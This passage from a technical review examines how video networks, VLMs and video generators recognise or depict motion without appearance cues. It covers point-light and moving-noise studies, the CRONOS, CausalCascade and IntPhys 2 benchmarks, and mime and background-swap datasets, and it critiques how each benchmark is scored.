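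The choices were also easy to narrow down. One participant described a social clip as two people fighting, but correctly picked "conversation" because the alternatives were sitting and sitting on a step stool. The same person thought another clip looked like cheerleading, but the correct choice was washing windows. So the 93.3% score partly measures how well people eliminate unlikely options.

A better experiment would show people and models the same frames, and vary the number of frames, whether they are consecutive or spread over the whole clip, and whether they show dots or a full body. If people also failed with eight consecutive frames of dots, ActPLD's input was too short. If models could name the action from eight frames of a full body but not from the same eight frames of dots, the frames contained enough information and the models failed because of the dots. If people could name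 the action from higher-resolution frames of dots taken from the whole clip but models still could not, the most likely explanation would be that the models perceive motion poorly.

Han, Wang and Zhang (2024) ran part of this experiment in *Flow Snapshot Neurons in Action*, testing action recognition networks and 88 people. They used software to find the joints in filmed clips of ten actions, then showed only the joints, as dots. With six dots and three frames spread evenly over the clip, people were right more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A few frames can therefore be enough to recognise an action if they span it.

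Networks trained on ordinary video did badly even with the full clip. On 60 actions from NTU RGB+D, where guessing gives 1.7%, six standard networks scored between 2.0% and 6.9%. Han and colleagues' network, whose only input is the estimated movement between frames, scored 20.4%. Too little input can't explain these low scores, so at least this older kind of model does have difficulty with dots.

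### The posture that remains in the dots

A point-light display does not isolate movement completely, because every frame still shows where the joints are. Han and colleagues tested this with a display in which each dot jumped to a new random place along the limb in every frame. No dot followed the body's movement, but people could still recognise actions from the changing posture.

Some VLMs can already use the posture in a single frame. *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 failed to recognise a still point-light figure as a person, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better. A slight rotation could still disrupt recognition, and one model mistook a rotated figure for a constellation. A future model might therefore do well on ActPLD by recognising poses, without getting better at following movement.

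### Making a video with no visible action in any frame

Appearance-free video removes the posture too. Each frame on its own is random noise, and the action becomes visible only when the noise moves. Ilic, Pock and Wildes (2022), in *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?*, made such a version of every clip in UCF-101, in three steps:

1. They filled a first frame $R_0$ with pixels of random colour.
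2. For each pair of neighbouring frames in the original video, they used a program called RAFT to estimate the optical flow $F$, which gives the distance and direction that each point moves.
3. They moved the noise pixels by the same amounts to get the next noise frame, and repeated this to the end of the clip.

In symbols, a noise pixel at position $x$ moves according to

$$R_t\big(x+F_{t-1,t}(x)\big)=R_{t-1}(x)$$

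Take a single row of six pixels, in which a hand covers positions 3 and 4 and moves one place to the right:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First frame | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Second frame | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 4 |

The values 7 and 1 move with the hand, and the 1 replaces the 9. The hand uncovers position 3, which takes its value from the starting pattern and is again 7. The hand isn't visible in either row alone, but comparing the two rows shows that something two pixels wide has moved.

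To check that single frames gave no clues to the action, Ilic and colleagues trained a network on them. It recognised 65.6% of actions from the original frames and 1.1% from the noise frames, about what guessing among 101 actions would give. Pictures of the optical flow contain no colour or texture, but they still gave 29.4% because the flow traces the outline of whatever moves. The noise is therefore needed to hide that outline.

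### What networks could learn from moving noise in 2022

Ilic and colleagues then trained and tested 11 video networks on the noise videos. The most accurate, X3D-M, scored 58.2% on the 101 actions, compared with 81.5% when trained and tested on the original clips. MViT dropped from 82.9% to 39.8%.

The comparison with people used five actions that are easy to confuse in still frames: swinging, lunges, push-ups, pull-ups and jumping jacks. Ten people scored 89.8% after practising on 20 clips of noise, while the best of the 11 networks scored 71.5%.

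The team closed this gap with a network called E2S-X3D, which processes ordinary frames in one stream and their optical flow in another. It scored 90.8% on the five actions and 73.9% on all 101. When both streams received ordinary frames, accuracy on the 101 noise actions fell by 30.7 points, so the gain came from the optical flow rather than from the extra network. However, E2S-X3D had an advantage specific to this test, because it estimated the flow with RAFT, the same program used to move the noise.

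### People and a two-pathway model without practice

Both the people and the networks in that study had practised on noise. Kumar and Giese (2026), in *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, examined how well people and networks do without that practice. They gave 22 people 20 labelled examples of the same five actions, all in ordinary video, then tested them on noise.

In the original noise videos, the background often stays still, so the moving body stands out. Kumar and Giese also made a harder version that replaces the noise with 500 dots on a black screen. The dots follow the optical flow but disappear after eight frames and reappear elsewhere, so the background flickers all the time.

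Their model, CG2-X3D, has a form pathway for ordinary frames and a motion pathway for optical flow, which it estimates with a different program from the one that made the videos. Between the flow estimate and the motion pathway is a coherence gate, which suppresses movement that disagrees with its surroundings. For each pixel, the gate takes the direction of movement at the 81 pixels in a 9-by-9 square, writes each as an arrow $\mathbf{n}_j$ of length 1, and measures the length of their average:

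$$c=\left\|\frac{1}{81}\sum_{j=1}^{81}\mathbf{n}_j\right\|$$

If all the arrows point the same way, $c$ is 1. If about 60% point right and 40% left, they mostly cancel and $c$ is about 0.2. The gate removes movement where $c$ is below 0.3 and weakens it where agreement is only partial. A limb usually moves as a block, so the gate lets its movement through, but it filters out most of the movement from flickering dots.

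All the models learned the five actions from ordinary video only. Guessing gives 20%:

| | Ordinary video | Moving noise | Flickering dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| CG2-X3D | 94.8% | 68.4% | 64.3% |
| Without the gate | 96.4% | 60.7% | 33.5% |
| Motion pathway only | 76.9% | 67.6% | 60.9% |
| Form pathway only | 95.5% | 24.9% | 19.7% |
| E2S-X3D | 99.7% | 52.4% | 42.1% |
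| SlowFast | 90.9% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
| MViTv2 | 100.0% | 26.8% | 20.9% |

MViTv2 made no mistakes on ordinary video but was close to chance on the dots. The single-pathway rows show that nearly all of CG2-X3D's success without appearance comes from the motion pathway, while the form pathway raises its accuracy on ordinary clips. The gate adds an impressive 31 points on the flickering dots, but the dots flicker in just the way that the gate filters out. Kumar and Giese did not, however, adjust the gate's settings on the appearance-free videos. A version that replaced the gated flow with a model of motion processing in the brain did almost as well on the noise (66.8%) but not on the dots (24.5%).

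Practice seems to help networks much more than it helps people. E2S-X3D scored 90.8% in the 2022 study after training on noise, and 52.4% in the later study without it. People scored 89.8% with practice and 84.0% without. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different selections of clips. People also had an advantage in the later study because they watched the same clips as ordinary video before being tested on noise and dots. Kumar and Giese suggest repeating the experiment with new clips and more than five actions.

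### Motion signals in the macaque brain

In monkeys, the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a brain region known mainly for recognising objects, also carries information about movement when appearance is removed. Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026), in *Better, But Not Sufficient*, recorded activity at 131 IT sites while two macaques watched 300-millisecond clips. They trained a decoder, a small network, to predict the direction of an object's movement from the activity recorded during ordinary clips. It still worked when the monkeys watched appearance-free versions.

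The team trained the same kind of decoder on the internal signals of video networks. These decoders could identify the direction of movement in ordinary clips but did no better than chance on the appearance-free ones. The networks had learned signals that change when an object moves but also depend on what the object looks like.

The clips lasted only slightly longer than ActPLD's eight frames would at 30 frames per second, so a quarter of a second can be enough to convey a direction. Naming an action is harder, since push-ups and lunges both involve moving down and up. The networks may also hold usable information about movement in noise that the decoder missed. A decoder trained on noise might find it, just as the 2022 networks did better than chance after training on noise.

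### VLMs and moving noise

VLMs do even worse. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) hid words, object outlines and moving scenes in 451 videos of noise. For the words and outlines, the noise inside the shape moves in the opposite direction to the noise around it. People named 98% of the contents, while all 29 models in the results table, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%.

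Unlike Kadambi and colleagues, this team also tested people and models at the same reduced frame rates, using 120 of the videos. People's accuracy fell from 95.6% at 30 frames per second to 59.4% at 10, 12.8% at 5 and zero at 1. This strengthens the doubt about ActPLD, because it shows that people can also fail when they see too few frames. But the four models scored zero at every rate, even those at which people did well.

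The models could identify many of the hidden shapes once another program had found the movement. Upadhyay and colleagues used a standard optical-flow method to draw the edges between regions moving in different directions. With these edges added to the frames, Qwen2-VL 7B's score rose from 0% to 51.5% and GPT-4o's to 59.1%. The improvement came almost entirely from words and outlines. On the moving scenes, which are closest to action recognition, the two models scored only 1.8% and 3.5%.

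Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the architecture of VLMs makes them unable to extract such patterns, partly because two models still scored zero after fine-tuning on 400 of the videos. That is a small training set; the networks of Ilic and colleagues learned to recognise actions in noise from thousands of clips. Those networks had different architectures, so VLMs may find the task harder, but a larger training set would be a fairer test. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (2026) proposes using hidden movement in CAPTCHAs, the online puzzles used to distinguish people from software. Its 600 items include 200 point-light actions.

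A network that fails on dots or noise may still use movement in ordinary video. In *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained video networks to identify 120 professional basketball players from their free throws. Networks trained on full images relied mostly on faces and jerseys. The same architectures, trained only on silhouettes or skeletons, relied on details such as foot placement and the bend of the elbow, and their accuracy fell less when a player's appearance changed. But when the task was telling free throws from three-point shots, even the networks trained on full images focused on the moving parts of the body.

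## The CRONOS benchmark: one physical event rendered with changed views, scenes and objects

Video generation models can generate a video from a single picture and a few sentences of text. If the picture shows a ball rolling towards the edge of a table, the model should make it fall to the floor. The fall should look just as believable if the ball is red instead of blue, or if the camera is on the other side of the table. *CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) tests this by changing one factor at a time in a rendered starting picture and scoring the videos that models generate from it. These videos are harder to score than labels, because a ball can fall in more than one correct way.

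### Three events and 675 starting situations

The benchmark covers three events simulated in Unreal Engine. In a fall, an object rolls across a surface and over the edge. In a collision, it hits another object. In an occlusion, it rolls behind something and reappears on the other side.

For falls and collisions, CRONOS uses every combination of five scenes, five objects (such as a tennis ball or a toy truck), three appearances and four camera positions, which gives $5\times5\times3\times4=300$ starting situations for each event. Occlusions have only 75 because they use a single camera position to ensure that the object disappears from view.

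Changing the camera or the object's colour does not change the physics, but changing the scene can alter the height of a fall, and changing the object alters its mass and friction. The text prompt also names the view, the object and its appearance, so the wording changes along with the picture. If a model's output changes when a ball is made red, the word "red" in the prompt may be partly responsible.

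A single picture doesn't show how bouncy a ball is or how smooth the floor is. CRONOS therefore includes three outcomes for each starting situation, rendered with a low, a medium and a high value of one physical property: elasticity for falls, the moving object's mass for collisions and friction for occlusions. The total is 2,025 videos. A benchmark with a single reference video would penalise a high bounce if the reference ball bounced low, whereas CRONOS gives a model credit for matching any of the three outcomes, though these are still only a small sample of what could happen.

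All the models received one starting frame. The Cosmos models and MAGI-1 were also tested with five frames, which show the object's speed and direction. Each model generated three videos per input from different random seeds. The seed determines the random noise the model starts from, so each seed gives a different video of the same situation.

### Five measures and a pass mark for each

Software scores each generated video from 0 to 1 on five measures:

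| Measure | Comparison | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Background stability | Background pixels with those in the first frame | 0.30 |
| Motion similarity | Movement with the closest of the three rendered outcomes | 0.57 |
| Appearance stability | Each object's visual features with those in the first frame | 0.48 |
| 3D shape stability | Each object's reconstructed shape with its shape in the first frame | 0.60 |
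| Physical plausibility | A VLM's answers to ten true-or-false questions with the expected answers | 0.49 |

The first four measures are averaged over roughly the worst 5% of frames, because a brief glitch can spoil a video for a viewer. For physical plausibility, a video with $w$ unexpected answers scores $1/(1+w)$, so it passes with one unexpected answer (0.5) but fails with two (0.33). A video succeeds only if it passes on all five measures and no object vanishes.

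The pass marks come from human ratings. Three people rated each of 540 generated videos from 1 to 5 on aspects such as how stable the background was and how plausible the motion was. A video counted as good on an aspect if its median rating was at least 3. Raising a pass mark lets fewer bad videos through but fails more good ones, so the team chose the mark at which the two error rates were closest.

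Begiristain and colleagues tested how far they could move each threshold without changing the ranking of the models. Most thresholds could move a lot, but the ranking holds only if the motion similarity threshold is at least 0.55. When the team resampled the human ratings, that threshold varied from 0.54 to 0.59, so it can fall slightly below the limit, contrary to the paper's claim. The raters saw no videos from the two strongest models, MiniMax-H3 and Cosmos3-Super, because those models came out later.

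The prompt for falls may also have lowered some scores. It describes an object that "vertically descends until it hits the ground", but one of the plausibility questions is whether the object falls in an arc, as a rolling object would. If the expected answer is yes, a model that followed the prompt literally would use up its one permitted error.

### Comparing a changed factor with a new random seed

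Suppose a model's motion similarity is 0.60 from one camera position and 0.40 from another. The difference may be due to the camera or to the randomness of generation. The sensitivity score therefore compares the effect of changing a factor, such as camera position, with the effect of changing the random seed.

Let $g$ be a group of videos that differ in only one factor and share a seed. For each measure $m$, the software takes the absolute difference between every pair of videos in the group and averages these differences to get $d_m(g)$. The average of $d_m(g)$ over all groups is $\bar d_m$. The software divides this by $\sigma_m$, the average difference between two videos made from the same input with different seeds. With $K$ measures, the sensitivity is the mean of the $K$ ratios:

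$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{\bar d_1}{\sigma_1}+\frac{\bar d_2}{\sigma_2}+\dots+\frac{\bar d_K}{\sigma_K}\right)$$

In an invented example, one measure gives scores of 0.60, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.50 for four camera positions. The six pairwise differences are 0.20, 0.10, 0.10, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.167. If a new seed typically changes the score by 0.12, the sensitivity to the camera is $0.167/0.12=1.39$. Three colours with scores of 0.60, 0.63 and 0.57 would have an average difference of 0.04, so the sensitivity to colour would be 0.33.

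A sensitivity above 1 means that changing the factor alters quality more than a new seed typically does, and a value below 1 means that it alters quality less. A value of 1 does not necessarily mean that the factor has a real effect as large as the noise. If a new camera position had no effect on average quality but changed the random errors as thoroughly as a new seed does, the sensitivity would still be about 1.

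Values slightly above 1 can also reflect sizable effects, because random and real differences do not add linearly. If both are normally distributed and the real differences between camera positions have a standard deviation $r$ times that of the seed noise, the sensitivity is $\sqrt{1+r^2}$. A value of 1.2 would then correspond to $r \approx 0.66$, meaning real differences about two-thirds as large as the noise.

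The noise level $\sigma_m$ is an average over all models. This makes the scores comparable, but a model whose results vary unusually widely from seed to seed can score above 1 even if it has no particular trouble with the changed factor.

### Few videos passed

These are the percentages of videos that passed on every measure, together with results from a small test on filmed events:

| Model | Rendered, one frame | Rendered, five frames | Filmed, one frame |
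|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 | 36 | – | 16 |
| Wan2.2 14B | 20 | – | 7 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 19 | 30 | 9 |
| Cosmos2.5 2B | 12 | 23 | 4 |
| Cosmos2.5 14B | 8 | 14 | – |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 6 | – | 2 |
| CogVideoX1.5 5B | 2 | – | 0 |
| MAGI-1 4.5B | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The models failed for different reasons. Cosmos3-Super usually got the event right, but objects changed appearance too much in about half of its falls and collisions. HunyuanVideo-1.5 kept its backgrounds fairly stable but failed on motion in up to 88% of videos. Wan2.2 had the steadiest backgrounds on falls and the best motion scores, yet its average plausibility was only 0.47. The conflicting instructions about falling may explain part of that low score. Even so, raters gave its videos 4.21 out of 5 for background stability and only 2.33 for plausible motion, which supports the team's conclusion that a clean-looking video can still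 show the wrong physics.

The 14-billion-parameter version of Cosmos2.5 did worse than the 2-billion-parameter version. The largest drop was in background stability, from 0.77 to 0.55 with five starting frames. The raters slightly preferred the larger model's motion (1.76 against 1.62), so it probably didn't model physics any worse. This comparison covers only one model family and one increase in size.

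Begiristain and colleagues left out closed models such as Veo and Sora so that others could reproduce the results. The pass rates therefore cover only open models.

### Which changes mattered most

Averaging the published sensitivities over the twelve combinations of model and number of starting frames gives:

| Changed factor | Falls | Collisions | Occlusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.10 |
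| Object | 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.14 |
| Camera position | 1.19 | 1.37 | – |
| Appearance | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Changing an object's colour or surface had the least effect. These averages don't support the abstract's claim that changes of viewpoint are especially harmful. For falls, moving the camera mattered slightly less than changing the scene or the object. With five starting frames, Cosmos3-Super had a camera sensitivity of 0.85 on falls, so a new camera position altered the quality of its videos less than a new seed typically does.

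The camera results are still the stronger evidence of a weakness, because the physical event is identical from every position. The contrast is clearest for MiniMax-H3, whose sensitivity on collisions was 0.57 to appearance and 1.52 to camera position.

The measures may also depend on the camera. Software that reconstructs a ball's 3D shape, for example, may do worse when the ball is small in the picture. As a control, one correct rendered outcome could be scored against the other two from each camera position. If its score were lower from some positions than from others, part of the sensitivity to camera position would come from the scoring.

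Models that passed more often tended to be less sensitive. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was $-0.87$ over the twelve combinations, where $-1$ would mean exactly opposite orders. This figure overstates the relationship because four of the models appear twice, and the success rate and the sensitivity score come from the same five measures. When an object vanishes, the video also gets the lowest possible score on three of those measures, so a model whose objects vanish only some of the time will have both a low success rate and large differences between its videos.

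### The same events on film

To see whether the results depend on rendering, Begiristain and colleagues filmed all three events with three objects and had seven models continue the footage from one frame. Each model produced 45 videos, for a total of 315. The models ranked nearly the same as they had on rendered footage, and the team concludes that the gap between rendered and real footage is small.

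The gap looks larger in the pass rates. MiniMax-H3 passed on about 7 of its 45 videos, but at its rate on rendered video it would have passed on about 16. All seven models together passed on about 17 videos, compared with the 44 expected from their pass rates on rendered video. On film, every model kept the appearance and shape of objects more stable, but plausibility fell for six of the seven. MiniMax-H3's plausibility fell from 0.91 to 0.58.

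Rendering therefore doesn't seem to have made the models look worse than they are. If anything, they did better on the rendered events, although the filmed test was small and used different scenes and objects. The paper reports no sensitivity scores for the filmed events, so this test gives little evidence on whether the effects of changing the camera or the scene carry over to real footage.

### What equal quality can hide

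The sensitivity score compares how good the videos are, so it can miss differences in what happens in them. Suppose a model makes a ball bounce high when seen from the left and hardly bounce when seen from the right. If each video closely matches one of the three accepted outcomes, both get high scores and the sensitivity is near zero. One such pair doesn't show that the camera position affected the bounce, because the picture doesn't show how bouncy the ball is. But if the ball bounced high from the left and low from the right with every seed, the camera position would be affecting how elastic the model makes the ball. Comparing the range of outcomes from each position would reveal this.

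The sensitivity score is useful only alongside the pass rate, because consistently bad videos also get a low sensitivity score. A model that froze every object in place would score nearly the same whatever the camera, scene or object. None of the eight models is that extreme, but HunyuanVideo-1.5 shows a milder form of this. It passed on 2% of collisions with an average sensitivity of 1.13, while Cosmos2.5 2B, also starting from one frame, passed on 17% with a sensitivity of 1.38.

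Results for changes of scene and object are also harder to interpret, because these changes alter the correct outcome. Begiristain and colleagues reply that a consistent model should still produce equally good videos of each variant. But a toy truck may be harder to predict than a ball, and people might find it harder too. So although high sensitivity to camera or appearance indicates a lack of robustness, high sensitivity to scene or object may partly reflect differences in difficulty.

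Like the divergence rate in Ctrl-A-Bias, the score doesn't measure the direction of a change. It can show that quality depends on the camera position, but not which position gives the worst videos. Averaging the signed differences between two positions would show which is worse, and random differences would cancel out.

### CausalCascade: changing one object and simulating the scene again

CausalCascade, a benchmark from October 2026, compares content directly. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*. They built 50 scenes in Blender with chains of events, such as a ball that tips a seesaw and starts a row of dominoes. For each variant, they deleted, moved or resized one object or changed its mass, then reran the simulation to find out what should happen. The benchmark has 2,832 variants, and the main test uses 225 pairs of original and altered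 scenes.

For each video, software marks every part of the picture where something moves. It then sorts these areas into motion that the original and altered versions share ($P$), motion that the change stopped ($S$) and motion that it added ($A$). Writing a hat for the generated pair, the two scores are

$$\text{Effect}=\frac{|S\cap\hat S|+|A\cap\hat A|}{|S\cup\hat S|+|A\cup\hat A|},\qquad \text{Preserve}=\frac{|P\cap\hat P|}{|P\cup\hat P|}$$

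Imagine a row of six dominoes in which the fourth is removed. In the simulation, motion covers positions 1 to 6 in the original and 1 to 3 in the altered version. Three invented models would score as follows:

| Motion in the generated pair | Effect | Preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Positions 1–6 in both videos | 0 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Positions 1–6, then 1–4 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| None in either video | 0 | 0 |

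The last model would look perfectly stable under CRONOS's sensitivity score, but here it gets zero on both scores.

All nine open models did badly, with Effect scores from 0.01 to 0.06 and Preserve scores from 0.10 to 0.30 across the four kinds of change. In one example, moving a domino should have stopped the chain before it forked, but in the generated video the dominoes kept falling along most of the chain.

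The low Effect scores partly reflect general errors in motion, not only a failure to respond to the change. Even with no change, the motion of the best model, Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, overlapped with the simulated motion by only 31%. A video could show a plausible response to a missing domino and still score poorly because the dominoes fall in slightly the wrong place. In a separate check of 90 videos, Li and colleagues found that 84% first went wrong at a basic level, such as an object changing or vanishing, or an event never happening.

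Changing the mass tests a model differently, because the starting picture stays the same and only the prompt gives the new mass. The model has to work out from that number that a heavier ball will tip a seesaw.

CausalCascade lacks two useful features of CRONOS. It accepts only one simulated outcome, although some scenes contain Galton boards, where a ball bounces down through rows of pegs and tiny differences can change its route. It also has no comparison with a new random seed to show how much Effect a model could score by chance.

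### IntPhys 2: telling possible events from impossible ones

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, avoid most of these scoring problems by supplying the outcome and testing whether a model can tell that it is impossible. Their 1,416 Unreal Engine videos come in sets of four. One set shows a ball rolling down a path:

| | Ball keeps straight on | Ball changes course |
|---|---|---|
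| **No bricks in the way** | Possible | Impossible |
| **Bricks in the way** | Impossible | Possible |

The answer depends on both the bricks and the ball's path. A model that always rates the same path as more suspicious gets half of the set right, the same as guessing. In other sets, objects vanish, change shape or jump from place to place while hidden.

VLMs judge directly whether each video is plausible. For models that predict video, the researchers measure "surprise", the difference between the model's predicted internal description of the next frames and what follows. The model is correct if its surprise is higher for the impossible video of a pair.

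People judged 96.4% of the main set correctly. The best predictive model, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5%, and the best VLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%, where guessing gives 50%. The model scores are inflated because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. The predictive models' percentages are consistent with a set of 506 pairs. With that many pairs, the best of twelve independent rounds of guessing would average about 53.6%, close to the 53.75% that two of the four predictive models scored. On a held-out set with one run per model, V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% and people scored 92.4%.

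IntPhys 2 also has a small set in which each video appears three times with tiny differences, such as moving clouds, and a model has to get all three right. Like the change of seed in CRONOS, this shows how much a model's behaviour depends on differences that shouldn't matter.

Later work casts doubt on prediction error as a measure of physical surprise. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap, where it either stopped or kept falling. Stopping was possible on the platform but impossible over the gap, yet V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error for stopping in both cases. Its error depended on the ball's path rather than on whether that path was possible, which is the bias that the sets of four in IntPhys 2 cancel out. Changing the colour throughout a clip could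 also lower the error.

How researchers average the error also matters. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) compared the error averaged over all predicted frames with the error at the place and time of the impossible event. For one small V-JEPA model, the two measures gave different answers on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, the overall average was right even though the error at the event was wrong.

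A different method has since come close to human accuracy on IntPhys 2. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) scored 93.3% using five geometric properties of the features that an image model extracts from each frame. The method recognises impossible events but doesn't generate possible ones. It can still help a generator by choosing the most plausible of several attempts. On Physics-IQ, a benchmark based on filmed experiments, this raised the score of a 24-billion-parameter version of MAGI-1 from 50.0% to 64.5%.

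## Live-action footage: what can be controlled when real people are filmed

Live-action footage avoids the objection that rendered people look artificial, but the camera records the person, the movement, the light and the setting together. Researchers have tried to separate them by collecting a matching set of clips, looking for footage that happens to lack the usual context, pasting a person from one clip into another, or filming under controlled conditions.

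### REAL: stock footage of MIME's actions

Cho and colleagues built REAL from 47 royalty-free clips on the stock-video site Pexels, one for each type of action in MIME. The people in these clips use real objects in suitable places, such as a barbell in a gym. The six VLMs scored almost perfectly on REAL in multiple choice and only slightly lower in free-form answers. The best of them got 52.3% in multiple choice on MIME's blank backgrounds.

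People's free-form score was about 12 points lower on REAL than on MIME. Cho and colleagues found that people described the real footage in more detail, so more of their correct answers fell below the similarity threshold. Multiple choice, where people scored nearly the same on both sets, is therefore the safer comparison.

The missing objects and settings are only one difference between the two sets:

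| | REAL | MIME, blank background |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and setting | Present | Absent |
| Clothes | Often suit the action | Casual |
| Picture | Filmed | Rendered |
| Movement | Handling real objects | Miming |
| Performer | Whoever appears in the stock clip | Two actors, shown as one character |
| Framing | Chosen by the stock photographer | Whole body, from well back |
| Training data | May include these clips | Unlikely to include these clips |

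REAL shows that the models can name the actions and handle the question format, but not how much of the gap comes from missing context. MIME's aligned backgrounds allow a rough estimate. If the models' accuracy on REAL was close to 100%, their average gap on blank backgrounds was about 62 points. Adding an aligned photograph closed 28 of those points. The other 34 could come from the missing objects, the clothes, the rendering or anything else in the table. If the Pexels clips were in the models' training data, that would inflate both their REAL scores and the gap.

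Separating context from rendering would take two more kinds of clip:

| | Objects and setting present | Objects and setting absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Filmed** | REAL | Filmed mime |
| **Rendered** | Rendered actions with props | MIME |

Cho and colleagues tried to remove the context from filmed clips by erasing objects and replacing backgrounds in REAL, but the results were inconsistent from frame to frame. Other researchers have instead collected existing footage of mime.

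### Mime on YouTube

In *Mimetics*, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) gathered 713 YouTube clips of people miming 50 of the 400 Kinetics actions. They searched in several languages for words such as "miming" and "invisible" and watched hours of video to find more clips, but still had to drop some actions. A standard video network trained on Kinetics scored 74.5% on ordinary Kinetics clips and 8.6% on the mimed ones. SIP-Net, which uses features from a network trained to estimate pose, fell from 32.8% to 14.2%. It kept a much larger share of its accuracy, although the Kinetics and mimed scores aren't exactly comparable because the Kinetics scores cover all 400 actions.

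Found footage is rarely free of all context. In one clip, soccer players celebrate a goal by pretending to bowl with the soccer ball, and the network predicts "shooting goal (soccer)". Weinzaepfel and Rogez marked whether an object or the scene gave a clue to the mimed action, and found no clue in 584 clips. The standard network classified 4.5% of these correctly and, calculated from its overall score, about 26% of the other 129. For SIP-Net, the figures are 12.7% and about 22%. SIP-Net's features mainly describe pose, yet it also did better on the clips with clues, so those clips may have been easier in other ways too. With found footage, an experimenter can't remove only the clue to check this.

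The performers' style also matters. Mime artists exaggerate, partly to suggest the missing object, and one moves his head a lot to show that he is reading a newspaper. SIP-Net scored 5.4% on the 203 clips of mime artists and 17.8% on the other 510. MIME used one professional actor and one amateur. People recognised both performers' actions equally well in multiple choice (99.0% and 98.8%), but one style could still be harder for models.

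MimeQA, the set of 806 questions about 101 mime performances, tests longer stories. Most models scored 20–30%, with a range from 19.4% to 38.3%, while people scored 86%. When Li and colleagues asked the questions without the video, the four open-weight models lost only one to seven points, so much of their score came from the wording of the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 38.3% to 15.5%, so it did get useful information from the video. Some of that information was written text, as Gemini scored 44.8% on videos containing text, such as a hand-held sign, and 31.8% on the rest.

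Two attempts to improve the scores had little effect on the questions closest to MIME, which ask what object or activity the mime is imagining. Fine-tuning a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model raised its overall accuracy from 22.5% to 26.6% but left its score on these questions at 7.1%. In a separate test on part of the benchmark, Li and colleagues gave the model action labels from a program that recognises actions from skeletons. Accuracy on these questions rose from 2.33% to 6.98%, which they call a critical gain. Those percentages match one and three right answers out of 43, so the model may have answered only two more questions correctly.

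Mimetics and MimeQA have faults that MIME lacks, including leftover props, written signs and exaggerated acting. But both show real people, so the low scores on them make it more likely that the models tested on MIME were genuinely poor at recognising mime.

The size of the problem is less certain, because scores depend heavily on the answer format. Zhou and colleagues tested a network called Slow-Only on Mimetics, and it scored 6.3% when choosing from all 400 Kinetics labels but 57.6% when choosing from five. InternVL3-8B, a VLM, scored 62.8% with five choices. Even if it got all 129 clips with a clue right, it must have got about 55% of the others right, well above the 20% expected from guessing. Its predecessor, InternVL2.5 8B, scored 31.4% on MIME, even with only four choices. The newer model may be better, the wrong options may have been easier to rule out, or the YouTube clips may have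 been in its training data. But the difference is large enough to suspect that rendering accounts for part of MIME's low scores.

### Moving a filmed person to another background

Found footage shows each performance in only one place. *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation* (Chung, Wu and Russakovsky, 2022) gets around this with software called HAT (Human-centric Analysis Toolkit). To make an Action Swap video, HAT cuts the person out of every frame of one Kinetics clip, erases the person from a second clip, fills the hole with generated background and pastes the first person in. The recorded movement stays unchanged. The method needs no filming or manual labelling, and processing the whole Kinetics validation set took 20 graphics cards about 20 hours. Only 5,631 of the 19,877 clips were suitable for swapping, because the person had to fill between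 5% and 50% of every frame.

The swapped videos have two scores. Let $a_i$ be the action of the person in video $i$, $b_i$ the action that belongs to the background, and $\hat y_i$ the model's answer. For $N$ videos,

$$\text{SHAcc}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i=a_i],\qquad \text{SBErr}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i=b_i]$$

SHAcc (swap human accuracy) is the share of videos in which the model predicts the person's action. SBErr (swap background error) is the share in which it predicts the action associated with the background. The two can add up to less than 100% because a model can also predict an unrelated action. Across 74 action recognition networks, SHAcc averaged 16.8% and SBErr averaged 29.5%.

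HAT also includes a control for the damage done by cutting and pasting, in which the new background comes from another clip of the same action. One network, TPN, scored 76.2% on the original clips, 69.3% on these same-action swaps and 18.8% when the background came from a random other action. The editing seems to cost only a few points, while the mismatch costs about 50. (The first score covers the whole validation set, including clips unsuitable for swapping.)

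In December 2025, Zhou and colleagues used these videos to compare three kinds of model. Slow-Only is a classifier trained on Kinetics, CLIP and SigLIP2 match single images to text, and InternVL3 is a VLM that accepts video:

| Model | Possible answers | SHAcc | SBErr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 400 | 11.7% | 26.2% |
| CLIP | 400 | 4.3% | 15.1% |
| SigLIP2 | 400 | 4.1% | 20.0% |
| Slow-Only | 5 | 35.8% | 55.4% |
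| CLIP | 5 | 29.3% | 53.7% |
| SigLIP2 | 5 | 25.5% | 58.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 5 | 40.3% | 48.8% |
| InternVL3-78B | 5 | 45.7% | 48.4% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that VLMs rely less on the background than the other models do. The five-choice results support this, but the advantage is modest, and part of it may come from receiving more frames, since CLIP and SigLIP2 received only the middle frame of each video. InternVL3's SHAcc rose and its SBErr fell when it received more frames.

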